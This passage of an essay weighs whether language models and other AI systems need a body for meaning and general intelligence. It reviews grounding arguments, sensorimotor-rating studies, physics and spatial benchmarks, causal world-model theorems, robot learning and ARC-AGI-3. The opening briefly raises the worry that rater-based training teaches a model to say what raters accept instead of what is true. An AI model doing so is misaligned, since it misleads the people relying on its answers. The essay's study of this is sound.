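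The human raters are a weak point in the argument because they can reward only what they believe to be true. Training might equally well give a model the job of saying what raters will accept, rather than what is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that representations can be inaccurate, since prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, but this doesn't show which job the training gives the model. Their case is stronger when the check doesn't depend on a person's opinion, such as running a program to see whether it crashes. Ma and Narayanan describe experiments in which a model generates its own training data and keeps only what passes an outside check.

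A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post on the final paper raised another objection, that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states produce the right behaviour. If that is enough for meaning, then even these controllers have meaningful states. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they don't claim that a system with meaningful states understands anything. Brain cells that represent edges, for example, don't understand edges. Their argument that a language model's words can be about the world undermines the premise that only the model's own sensing and acting can connect its words to the world. But they have no argument that the model understands those words, and don't claim to have one.

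Their account implies that connecting a language model to a robot doesn't necessarily give its words more meaning. In Google's SayCan project, a language model asked to bring an apple broke the task into steps, such as finding the apple and picking it up, and other software made the robot carry them out. Nobody trained the model on whether the robot succeeded, so on this account the robot's body added nothing to the meaning of the model's words. By contrast, an agent in a 3D virtual world learned that an unfamiliar object was called a "dax", and training rewarded it for picking up the right object when told to. Its word "dax" is therefore about daxes, although neither they nor the agent's body are physical. The 2026 post adds that newer robot models differ from SayCan because their training ties what they see and do to whether the action works.

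The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) again concludes that language models can meet both conditions without a body. Having a body is also not enough, because whether a system meets the conditions depends on how it learned.

### Chalmers's pure thinker

Chalmers attacks the argument at a more general level. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense. It would have no sight, no hearing, no feeling of its own body and no mental images. The idea has a long history. In the eleventh century Avicenna described a man who comes into existence floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed. Aristotle and Aquinas believed that humans can't think without the senses, but they made an exception for beings such as angels.

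An AI system that thinks only about arithmetic seems conceivable. It might judge that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, and he looks for such a reason in the main theories that tie thought to the senses, the body or the environment. Each theory has a weak version, which applies to some thinking, and a strong version, which applies to all of it. Only the strong versions would rule out such a system, and he finds the evidence for them poor. Even Barsalou, who holds that human concepts are partial re-enactments of perception, allows that an AI system might have concepts of another kind.

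A pure thinker could think about itself, about causes and about possible laws of nature. It couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", and perhaps not "walking" either. It might work out that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing what any of them looks like. It also couldn't think about Obama or water in the ordinary way, because nothing connects it to them. Chalmers therefore considers a being that can read and write but has no other senses. It could borrow "Obama" and "water" from the people it talks to, but its grasp of "red" would still be incomplete, much like a blind adult's.

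Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses wouldn't by itself stop language models from thinking, not that they do think. His argument works against the strongest version of the requirement claim, in which the body is part of what thinking is. It is weaker against the developmental version, because conceiving of a finished thinker doesn't explain how one could come into existence. Chalmers himself thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think.

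### Ma and Narayanan: grounding without a body

In January 2026, Ma and Narayanan defended their intermediate position by asking what each of their four properties of intelligence needs.

Motivation needs grounding, they say, because an agent with a goal must rank some states of the world above others. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so the ranking must come from outside the symbols. Prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from statistics alone. To understand causes, an agent must act in surroundings with consistent rules and see what changes, but they think those surroundings can be digital. Learning from experience requires a way to tell better states from worse, which again needs grounding, and a way to reach the better ones. Programs without bodies have long been able to find ways to reach better states, and some have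 become better than any human at chess and Go by playing against themselves.

They also think interaction solves the Chinese room problem, because an agent that acts gets feedback. This is the robot reply with a digital world in place of the physical one. Searle's answer to the robot reply, whether or not it is right, applies equally here, and they don't discuss it.

Ma and Narayanan's argument isn't circular, though it is reasonable to suspect that their definition of intelligence settles the matter in advance. They took its four properties from five established definitions, including Legg and Hutter's, none of which mentions a body. But one of the properties might still have turned out to need a body, just as football requires lungs even though its rules don't mention them. For the same reason, their observation that none of the properties "explicitly requires" embodiment isn't enough.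 They have to show that a digital agent could have all four, and their case is weakest for the one that concerns causes, because knowing what happens when one edits a file isn't the same as knowing what happens when one drops a plate.

More of Ma and Narayanan's conclusion comes from how they define grounding. They count a symbol as grounded if it has a consistent, causal link to something outside the system of symbols, such as a website. Harnad requires a link to the physical world, which rules out the digital agent. Accepting Ma and Narayanan's definition already means agreeing that a physical world is optional.

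Ma and Narayanan's argument is also about general intelligence, not specifically the human kind. They say an agent can be intelligent without any intuition for how physical things behave, though a mind without it would not be very human-like. They think a machine could acquire this intuition from recordings, but concede that a body may be the only practical way to get it. They also expect AI to arise first from embodiment, so they disagree with people who build robots mostly about what is possible in principle.

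### Every agreed example has a body

*NeuroAI and Beyond*, a paper from a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, also appeared in January 2026. It presents the opposing hypothesis, that general intelligence does need a body, and bases it largely on the agreed examples.

All the agreed examples of intelligence have bodies. This shows that a body is compatible with intelligence, but it is weak evidence that one is necessary, because the examples share many other features. They are all made of cells, carry DNA and will die. If a body were necessary because every example has one, DNA would be necessary too, and no machine could be intelligent, even one with a body. The examples are also not independent, because octopuses, chimpanzees and people all descend from the same early animals, which already had bodies. *What General Intelligence Requires* favours a role for the body, but it treats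 human intelligence as a sample of one and warns against mistaking that sample for a definition.

The word "agreed" is also a problem. Language models are the obvious candidates for intelligence without a body, but they are not an agreed example, partly because many researchers think intelligence needs a body. Excluding them for that reason, and then citing the remaining examples as evidence that intelligence needs a body, would assume the conclusion. *NeuroAI and Beyond* also suggests a broad description of intelligence as behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. Only something with a body does that, so this definition favours the view that intelligence needs a body at least as strongly as Ma and Narayanan's favours the opposite view.

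The hypothesis also depends on a distinction between simulated and actual general intelligence. The distinction is clear for rain, since, as Searle remarked, a simulated rainstorm won't get anyone wet. But a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. The question is whether intelligence is more like rain or more like chess, and a list of intelligent animals can't answer it.

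*NeuroAI and Beyond* gives a better reason for embodiment. An agent that explores on its own, changes its surroundings and is changed by them gets experience that a fixed dataset can't provide, along with rewards and punishments that matter to it. But this is a reason to want feedback, and the workshop's definition of an embodied system includes simulated ones with sensors, a body with physical constraints and an identity that lasts over time. An agent with a simulated body in a simulated world would qualify. Ma and Narayanan, who reserve the word "embodied" for physical presence, would call the same agent disembodied and say that it could be intelligent. The two papers therefore need not disagree about whether that agent could be intelligent, but they do disagree about one that works among files and websites without even a simulated body.

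## What models trained on text and images know about the physical world

A language model has never dropped a plate, but its training text contains many descriptions of people dropping things. Researchers can measure how much the model has learned about plates and compare this with what people know, without settling what, if anything, the word "plate" means to the model.

### How text can carry physical knowledge

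Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, explain how a program could learn about the world by predicting words. It can learn that "morning" often follows "Good" by doing little more than counting. But if a story describes a wine glass sliding off a tray above a stone floor, the next sentence will probably mention broken glass, and a model that has learned something about glass, stone and falling will predict that sentence better than one that has only counted word pairs. Over enough text, training for better predictions therefore favours internal structure that resembles the world the writers described.

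A vocabulary also contains thousands of distinctions that earlier speakers found useful, and a model that learns the vocabulary gets the distinctions too. Hardly anyone could invent number words, for example, but children learn them easily along with the rest of their language. People who have no number words struggle with exact quantities, even if they live among people who count.

However, physical knowledge helps a model predict text only when that knowledge affects what people write. Cooks rarely write down how hard they squeeze an egg, so a model can predict recipes very well without learning how hard to squeeze one.

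Lupyan and colleagues also think that language helps form human thought as well as express it. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning and with working out what other people think. These children can see, move and handle things, so a body and plenty of physical experience apparently aren't enough for these abilities to develop in the usual way. More speculatively, Lupyan and colleagues predict that AI systems trained without language could match other animals but would struggle with more distinctively human skills, such as reasoning by analogy. Testing this would require systematically comparing networks trained with and without language, which they propose but don't do.

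Some older findings show that text does carry information of this kind. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found that models trained only on text recover part of the structure of human colour perception. Roughly, words for colours that look alike to us have similar vectors. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later fitted a simple formula to a language model's internal numbers and could read off where a place is in the world. Presumably this works because people write about neighbouring places together and describe journeys between them. Their result shows that the information is in the model, but not that the model uses it when someone asks for directions.

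A model can also learn from recordings of one child's experience. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of video, with transcripts of the speech, from a camera that a child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match words with the images that occurred at the same time. When it had to choose which of four pictures showed a named object, such as a ball, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

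The network learned a lot from about 1% of a child's waking hours, but it had no control over what it saw. The child decided where to crawl and what to pick up, and the network received only the resulting pictures, much like the kitten in the gondola. It couldn't turn a cup over to see the bottom. Still, the child's actions affected what the network learned, because the video showed the things the child had chosen to approach and hold.

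### How models rate words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of what models and people know about physical experience. It uses two large collections of people's numerical ratings of English words. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for features such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including the sense of the inside of the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. About 4,400 words appear in both.

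Xu and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and to PaLM and Gemini from Google, four times each. At first the models kept answering that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the team asked how much *human beings* experience each thing. The results therefore measure what the models have learned about people's experience.

GPT-4's ratings of how pleasant words are had a correlation of 0.93 with the average human rating, where 1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly. The correlation was 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. The touch and hand or arm results were among its better ones for the senses and movement, and all four models generally did worse on such features than on the others. But GPT-4 reached only 0.64 for how exciting a word is, which has no direct connection with any sense or limb. Some features are harder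 to rate, and people disagree about them too.

To allow for this, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with an individual person about as well as two people agree with each other. GPT-4 passed on all seven features unrelated to the senses or movement, on four of the six senses and on two of the five body parts. It agreed with individuals about hand and arm actions slightly better than they agreed with one another. The other three models passed on nine of their 21 comparisons for the seven features unrelated to the senses or movement, and on none of the rest.

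The team also looked at how whole words relate to each other. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, for example, but people consider pasta more similar to noodles than to roses because pasta and noodles also look and taste alike. On this measure, the two OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the senses than on features unrelated to the body, but much worse on movement. The Google models did much worse on both the senses and movement, with no significant difference between the two. The evidence that models do especially badly on movement is therefore less consistent than the evidence that they do worse on bodily experience in general.

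Xu and colleagues suggest either that people describe movement less often than other things, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having moved. The results can't distinguish these explanations. If the first is correct, a model that read enough descriptions of movement would catch up without a body.

Training on images seems to help. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly in features that people associate with vision, and the strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much it improved. For the Google models, the figure was 26%. Touch also improved, perhaps because things that look rough usually feel rough. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and the companies have not published enough detail to separate the effects.

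### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Xu and colleagues collected the OpenAI ratings in 2023, and later studies show that a low score doesn't always mean the knowledge is missing. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* reports an experiment on four models that changed only which words appeared together. When each list contained words of similar visual strength, plus some highly visual words for comparison, the average correlation with human vision ratings rose from 0.35 to 0.61. The improvement also makes it less likely that the models were just recalling the published ratings, since rearranging the lists shouldn't make those easier to remember. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports a related effect, in which sensory cues in the prompt shift a text-only model's internal representations toward the cued sense.

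Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026, *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings. The similarity between the model's arrangement of English words and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model also matched people better on movement. Training the model to answer questions about the senses improved its ratings little. The human ratings came from people who had touched and smelled things, so the improvement shows how much a model without a body can learn from people's reports of their experience.

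Chlapanis and colleagues found a difference that is harder to explain away. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked what came to mind. People often answer with feelings and inner states. The models listed fewer of these and more words that are merely associated with the noun. No model's pattern of answers correlated above 0.37 with the human pattern, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. That is a slightly high standard for a single model, because one person's answers would match the group's less closely. Larger models did not reliably match people better.

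When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked for ratings of nouns on 14 named features, such as emotion and touch, the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people, and here larger models did better. So the models have learned a good deal about how people experience justice, and they differ from people more in how they use that knowledge than in how much of it they have.

### Predicting what will happen

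Rating how much people use their hands with a ball is easier than predicting where a particular ball will go. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 models on still pictures of chain reactions. Someone pushes a ball, which sets off a series of seesaws, pendulums, dominoes and other devices, and the model has to predict who in the picture dies. The pictures come in 427 pairs. The two pictures in each pair differ in one measurement, such as the width of a seesaw's counterweight, which determines whether one particular person survives. A model that gives the same answer about that person for both pictures is right exactly half the time.

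The leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were right about that person in at most 75% of pictures. They correctly predicted what would happen to everyone in both pictures for at most 40% of pairs. For one pair, Claude Opus 5.5 described a plausible chain reaction but mixed up in which picture the seesaw would tip.

Misreading the pictures explains little of this. When Ferrara replaced them with exact coordinates in text, the newest Claude models improved by at most 6 percentage points. Telling the models which step to think about didn't help much either. But when Ferrara wrote out the calculation that decides the outcome, including the necessary numbers, the leading models were right about the person 80% to 92% of the time.

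A still picture can't show some of those numbers, such as a ball's speed when it reaches a ledge. Many people would probably also miss that a slightly wider counterweight is enough to stop a seesaw from tipping. The test shows that models often don't find the right calculation unless someone gives it to them. It doesn't show that a body would fix this, since people who have played on seesaws don't usually calculate turning forces either.

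Other tests do include people. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) covers a broad range of spatial tasks, while *StateSight* (2026) has three tasks that require reconstructing a spatial arrangement. The models in the table are a little older than the newest ones Ferrara tested.

| Test | Task | People (%) | Model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Show, Don't Tell* | Perception | 97.4 | GPT-5.4: 74.6 |
| | Understanding | 85.7 | GPT-5.4: 44.3 |
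| | Reasoning | 77.9 | GPT-5.4: 56.6 |
| | Interaction | 87.6 | GPT-5.4: 69.7 |
| *StateSight* | Task 1 | 80.8 | GPT-5.5: 59.3 |
| | Task 2 | 68.8 | GPT-5.5: 33.3 |
| | Task 3 | 64.3 | GPT-5.5: 28.3 |

The largest gap in the first test is in understanding, and it remained when a model answered with pictures instead of words. The best image-making model scored 54.5% overall, against 61.0% for GPT-5.4 and 87.8% for people. In the second test, people and models often had trouble with the same items. People found 22 of the 60 items hard, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both failed 16 of these. Of the 19 items that people found easy, both models solved eight and both failed five. *StateSight* also reports a second set of scores, where Claude Sonnet 5 does better on two of the three tasks, but neither model reaches the human average on any task in either set.

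A model trained on video does almost as well as people on a test called Physion, in which people or models watch the start of a simulated scene for about a second and a half and predict whether two objects will touch. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the model V-JEPA2 was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for people (*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*). V-JEPA2 had learned from video without acting, and the researchers then trained a small additional network to turn its internal representations into predictions.

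But V-JEPA2 and people did well on different kinds of scenes. The model scored about 12 percentage points higher than people on scenes where objects link together, and lower by about as much on rolling and sliding. On dominoes it scored 58%, compared with 69% for people. The model's majority answer differed from people's on 26% of the scenes, while the majority answers of two halves of the human group differed on only 5%. If the model's errors were unrelated to people's, their answers would differ on more than a third of the scenes, so the errors overlap somewhat. Li and colleagues suspect that people imagine how a scene will continue, while the models rely more on what such scenes usually look like. Their evidence is a correlation between features of the scenes and the answers, which supports this explanation but doesn't establish it.

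### Mathematics without a body

Systems without bodies have achieved very different results in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult math problems. When the tier launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article by the outlet QbitAI. GPT-6 Astra then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

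GPT-6 Astra was also one of the models Ferrara tested. It can solve mathematics problems that are far beyond most people, but it can't reliably work out whether a seesaw will tip. This is another example of Moravec's paradox, although here the model doesn't have to move anything.

The mathematics results rule out the claim that a system needs a body of its own to do advanced abstract reasoning. They don't show that such a system has general intelligence, because mathematics is only one kind of task. *What General Intelligence Requires* objects more broadly that better scores can't show that a system meets all the requirements for general intelligence if the tests cover only some of them. That objection is reasonable, but the paper also counts something as a requirement only if a system without it would fail across a substantial range of tasks. So if a body is a requirement, there should be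 a substantial range of tasks on which systems without bodies keep failing.

Models have clear weaknesses in physical prediction, but V-JEPA2 came close to human accuracy on Physion without a body, and the leading models did much better on Ferrara's chain reactions once they had the right calculation. Neither result suggests a barrier that only a body could remove. The results also don't show that more video and text will be enough, and a test that involves only watching and answering can't measure the ability to act.

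It is less clear whether human-like intelligence requires a body. Models make different mistakes from people on Physion and associate different things with justice. Having a body might explain these differences. But people also have brains, emotions and a childhood, and learn from far less text than these models do. None of these studies separates the effect of having a body from the effects of these other differences.

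### Borrowed experience

A supporter of the requirement claim has a good reply to all of this, which is that these systems relied on the experience of people with bodies. Someone had to drop a glass, notice what happened and write about it before a model could learn from the description. Even mathematics began with people who counted animals and measured fields. Lupyan and colleagues say that the intelligence of language models depends on the mental work of countless human minds, and those minds all had bodies. Even if a model can be intelligent without a body of its own, this doesn't show that intelligence could exist if nothing had ever had a body.

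Language models also learn from an enormous record of other people's experience. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Much of that text summarises things that took far longer to live through than to write down. People learn from vastly less text, which suggests that direct experience may be a more efficient way to learn, even if it isn't the only way.

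In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out that if language contains rich sensory information, the line between linguistic and embodied knowledge blurs. A text-trained model is therefore a good example of a mind that developed without bodily experience of its own, as a blind person learns about colour without seeing it, but a poor example of one that developed without drawing on anyone's bodily experience.

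This reply defends the body requirement only by changing it, because it no longer requires the learner to have a body, only that somebody does. That is close to what Farmer calls provenance. The revised claim may well be true, but if learning from other people's experience counts, nobody has to build a robot to reach general intelligence.

To test the revised claim, researchers would need to train a system without anything that people had written, chosen or photographed. Nobody has yet produced a broadly capable system this way. The closest examples are programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves. They can learn without records of human games, but people gave them the rules, and board games are a very small part of what a general intelligence must handle.

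Borrowing also works only for experience that people can record. The ratings that Wu and colleagues used show that asking people is enough to close some gaps in a model's knowledge. The fingertip signals that Brooks described are harder to borrow, because people use them constantly but can't put them into words.

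## What acting teaches that watching does not

Someone who only watches a recording, even a perfect one, often can't tell whether one thing causes another or the two just happen together.

Suppose that in 100 typical days, air pressure is low on 25, and storms come on 20 of those days and on no others. A barometer's needle is low whenever the pressure is, so someone who watches the needle and the sky will find an 80% chance of a storm when the needle is low. If this person then opens the case and pushes the needle down every day, the air pressure doesn't change. Storms still come on 20 days in 100, so the chance of a storm with the needle down is now 20%.

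Statisticians write the difference like this:

P(storm | needle low) = 80%

P(storm | do(needle low)) = 20%

The "do" marks an intervention, an action that sets a variable from outside. The observer can't calculate the second figure from the first. If low needles caused storms, the records would look the same, but pushing the needle would bring a storm 80% of the time. Recording the air pressure as well wouldn't help, because the needle and the pressure always move together, so there is never a day when only one of them is low.

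An observer could test whether a low barometer needle causes storms by pushing a high needle down on five separate days. No storm will come. If low needles did cause storms, and each left a 20% chance of a dry day, five dry days in a row would happen only about once in 3,000 tries (0.2⁵). The observer could also find out without touching the needle, by seeing it get stuck by accident, watching someone else push it, or reading a book about the weather.

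### What a capable agent must know

An agent that still makes good decisions after someone has intervened on its environment must know something about causes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that anyone who could see such an agent's decisions under enough different interventions could work out which things in the environment cause which, and how strongly.

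As a rough example, suppose a program reads a barometer and cancels a boat trip whenever the chance of a storm is above 50%. It should cancel when the needle drops by itself, but let the boat sail when it learns that someone pushed the needle. If it gets both right, it has distinguished a symptom of bad weather from a cause.

An outsider can also work out probabilities from the program's decisions. Suppose someone could force the pressure low with probability *p* and high otherwise, and the program had to decide whether to cancel a trip without seeing the needle. The chance of a storm would be 0.8 × *p*, so a good program that cancels when this chance exceeds 50% would start cancelling when *p* passed 62.5%. An outsider who knew the 50% rule and saw the decision change at that point could divide 0.5 by 0.625 to get 0.8, the chance of a storm when the pressure is low.

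The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and its own decision must not affect the environment, just as cancelling a boat trip doesn't affect the weather. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment. If the agent's decisions are good but not perfect, they reveal only an approximate model, which may omit weak causes. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment.

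Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that pursue goals in several steps, such as a robot that has to find an engineer and then report a broken machine. If an agent reaches many such goals nearly as often as the best possible agent would, its choices contain a world model. People use that term loosely, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, but here it means a model that predicts what each action will lead to. To extract the model, one gives the agent a choice between two goals that it can't both reach. Its choice shows which of them is more likely to succeed, and many such choices narrow down the probabilities. The error in each one is at most:

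√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If P is one half and the best possible agent can handle goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 10 percentage points. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent would have to handle goals of up to 101 steps for the same limit on the error.

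This theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, and that the agent can observe all of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the last assumption. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, because they don't need a world model. The model also may not identify every cause. If two things always change at the same moment, an agent can predict the results of its actions without knowing which one causes the other to change.

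Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Brooks, who thought a robot could use the world itself in place of a model. They are right that an agent with long-term goals must learn how its environment works. But they prove only that the agent's choices contain this information, and they acknowledge that this doesn't show the agent uses it to plan. A simple robot like Brooks's Allen may not need a model.

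Neither theorem requires a body, and a digital environment is enough if it meets the assumptions. The theorems also describe what a capable agent must know, not how it must have learned it. Richens and Everitt add that no agent can learn a causal model if its training data are insufficient to identify the causes. The agent therefore needs data that identify them, but those data might come from someone else's experiments.

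### Learning to experiment by watching

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to be a scientist by reading about other people's experiments. In their simplest test, five variables, A to E, influence each other in ways that change from one round to the next. The agent can first set each variable once and see how the others change. It then has to make a specified variable as large as possible.

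During training, the agent only imitated an expert program that did this nearly perfectly. It never acted for itself. Lampinen and colleagues left out every case in which D influences E, even indirectly. They then tested the agent on cases in which E depended most strongly on a path through D, so the agent had to discover a connection it had never seen in training. It came close to the best possible score. None of four simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever earlier action had produced the highest value, matched the expert's choices as closely as the agent did.

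In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in that round. The agent learned to experiment only on those five, even when that set was new to it. In another test, an agent had to find out whether an object's colour, shape or texture determined the reward. It could use a "magic wand" to change an object's features, then pick the object up to see whether it earned the reward. Agents learned this task better when they were also trained to predict short explanations, such as that shape determined the reward.

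Explanations made an even larger difference when the training data alone could not show which feature determined the reward. During training, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unusual shape, and the same happened with colour and texture. An explanation can therefore partly replace an experiment, if its writer knows the answer.

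The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had learned only by predicting text. They gave it four worked examples of the colour, shape and texture task, described in words. The examples covered two of the three features, and the test case depended on the third. Chinchilla solved it only when the examples included explanations and reasoning.

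These results refute the claim that a system trained only on recordings can't learn how to investigate causes. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence when someone else reads about them. A model trained on many accounts of people experimenting with instruments might well suggest pushing the barometer's needle.

The learner still needs to be able to act, though. The agents had to intervene at test time because observing was not enough, and someone had to perform the experiments in the training data. The tests used small systems with a few permitted actions, and the agents had unlimited examples from a nearly perfect expert, which a child or a robot doesn't have. Lampinen and colleagues say they don't consider passive learning as good as active learning, which can be much more efficient in people, animals and machines.

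### V-JEPA 2: a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

V-JEPA 2, the video model that came close to human accuracy on Physion, shows how much a model can learn from a small amount of action data. It first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, according to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field. The training program hid parts of each video, and the model predicted an internal summary of what was missing rather than the exact pixels, so it didn't have to guess the position of every leaf on a tree. After training on video alone, it could identify the kind of movement in a clip 77.3% of the time on a standard test.

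But such a model can't predict what will happen if a robot arm moves five centimetres to the left. Its developers trained it further on 62 hours of robot recordings that included the arm's movements, and it learned to predict how each movement changed the scene (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). The recordings had no labels showing which attempts had succeeded. The model could then control real robot arms in places that weren't in its training data, without a reward or any training for the particular task. It worked on tasks that involve grasping objects, though people had to give it intermediate goals.

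The model chooses a movement by predicting the results of many possible movements and picking the one that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. This takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a method that generates full images, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

V-JEPA 2 learned from 62 hours of robot data and more than 16,000 times as much ordinary video. The kittens in the gondola also caught up after a couple of days of walking. In both cases, after a lot of watching, there seems to have been only a little left to learn from acting. But V-JEPA 2 didn't perform the actions itself. It learned from recordings of robots, so it was more like Lampinen's imitators than like a walking kitten. The recordings were useful because they paired each movement with its result.

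A low score on robot tasks doesn't necessarily mean that a model has had too little experience of acting, because a better design can also raise the score. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that a later version, V-JEPA 2.1, succeeded in 35.2% of trials on four kinds of robot-arm task. Replacing only the part that predicts the effects of actions raised this to 58.3%, and the full Slot-JEPA model reached 86.1%. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes models that need only a picture of the final goal, without pictures of the intermediate steps. On three tasks with a real arm, larger models generally did better, and success usually fell as the tasks became more complex.

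Video also taught one robot to try again after a failed grasp. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) compares several models that control a robot arm. When two of them failed to grasp an object, they didn't open the gripper and try again, because no robot in their training data had ever done so. VLA-JEPA did try again, because it had also trained on videos of people, who often miss and retry. The paper argues that trying again requires no new knowledge of physics, only knowing when to do it. It is plausible that watching teaches when to do something and recorded actions teach how to do it with a particular arm, but the evidence is fairly thin, with only ten trials per task.

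### Does experience have to be physical?

In their April 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that imitating human data limits what AI can achieve, and that future agents will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Both are known for their work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The agents they describe would learn over long periods instead of in short conversations. Their rewards would depend on the results of their actions rather than on a person judging in advance which actions look good.

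An agent can learn by acting without having a physical body. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, Silver and Sutton say the era of experience began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof learned by trying out proofs in a formal system that checks whether each step is valid, so it had nothing physical to handle. In the future they describe, agents would mostly act through software, and TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) lists physical manipulation among the "legacy options" for when software isn't available.

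In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said a machine that learns from experience could be a robot, but "it also could live entirely on the internet". He suggested that it might direct internet traffic or work as a personal assistant. His other examples can give the impression that a body is necessary. In a June 2025 talk, he showed a video of a baby crawling around and examining its toys to illustrate what language models can't do, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). Sutton and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning, so they have a commercial interest in machines that learn from experience.

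Sutton objects to simulations because, he says, the world is vastly more complex than any program someone could write to imitate it. One of his examples is the friction and wear in a robot's motors. Another is what his interviewers are thinking, which he could not learn from any simulation. An agent on the internet would never touch anything, but it would meet real people with thoughts of their own. Sutton's objection therefore applies to environments that are too small, whether or not they are physical.

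One of the interviewers replied that some companies train self-driving cars mostly in simulation and it seems to work. Javed answered that engineers had to keep comparing the simulation with real roads and correcting it. He would rather have the agent build its own simulation and correct it from experience. His answer is reasonable, but it implies that practising in a simulation can be useful.

Sutton also said that no AI system yet learns a model of the world and then plans with it, though he allowed there might be a counterexample. V-JEPA 2 seems to be one. Javed makes a narrower claim, that no system does this with abstract concepts it has discovered for itself. Predicting where an arm will be in a moment doesn't meet that standard.

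### ARC-AGI-3: exploring a digital world

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of learning by acting, built by the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player is not told the rules or the goal, and has to try things to work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and then do it. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures, but rely on basic ideas that people normally learn early in life, such as that objects persist, fall and bounce.

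The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because using fewer suggests that the player has understood the game instead of trying everything. For each level, it is:

(human actions / AI actions)²

A model that takes 100 actions where a good human player takes 10 therefore scores 1% for that level. Later levels count for more.

People can solve 100% of the games in the sense that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. The Foundation left out games that didn't meet this standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

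When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI models could hardly play it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one setup and 99.9% with another. The early scores were therefore weak evidence that a mind has to learn to explore with a body first.

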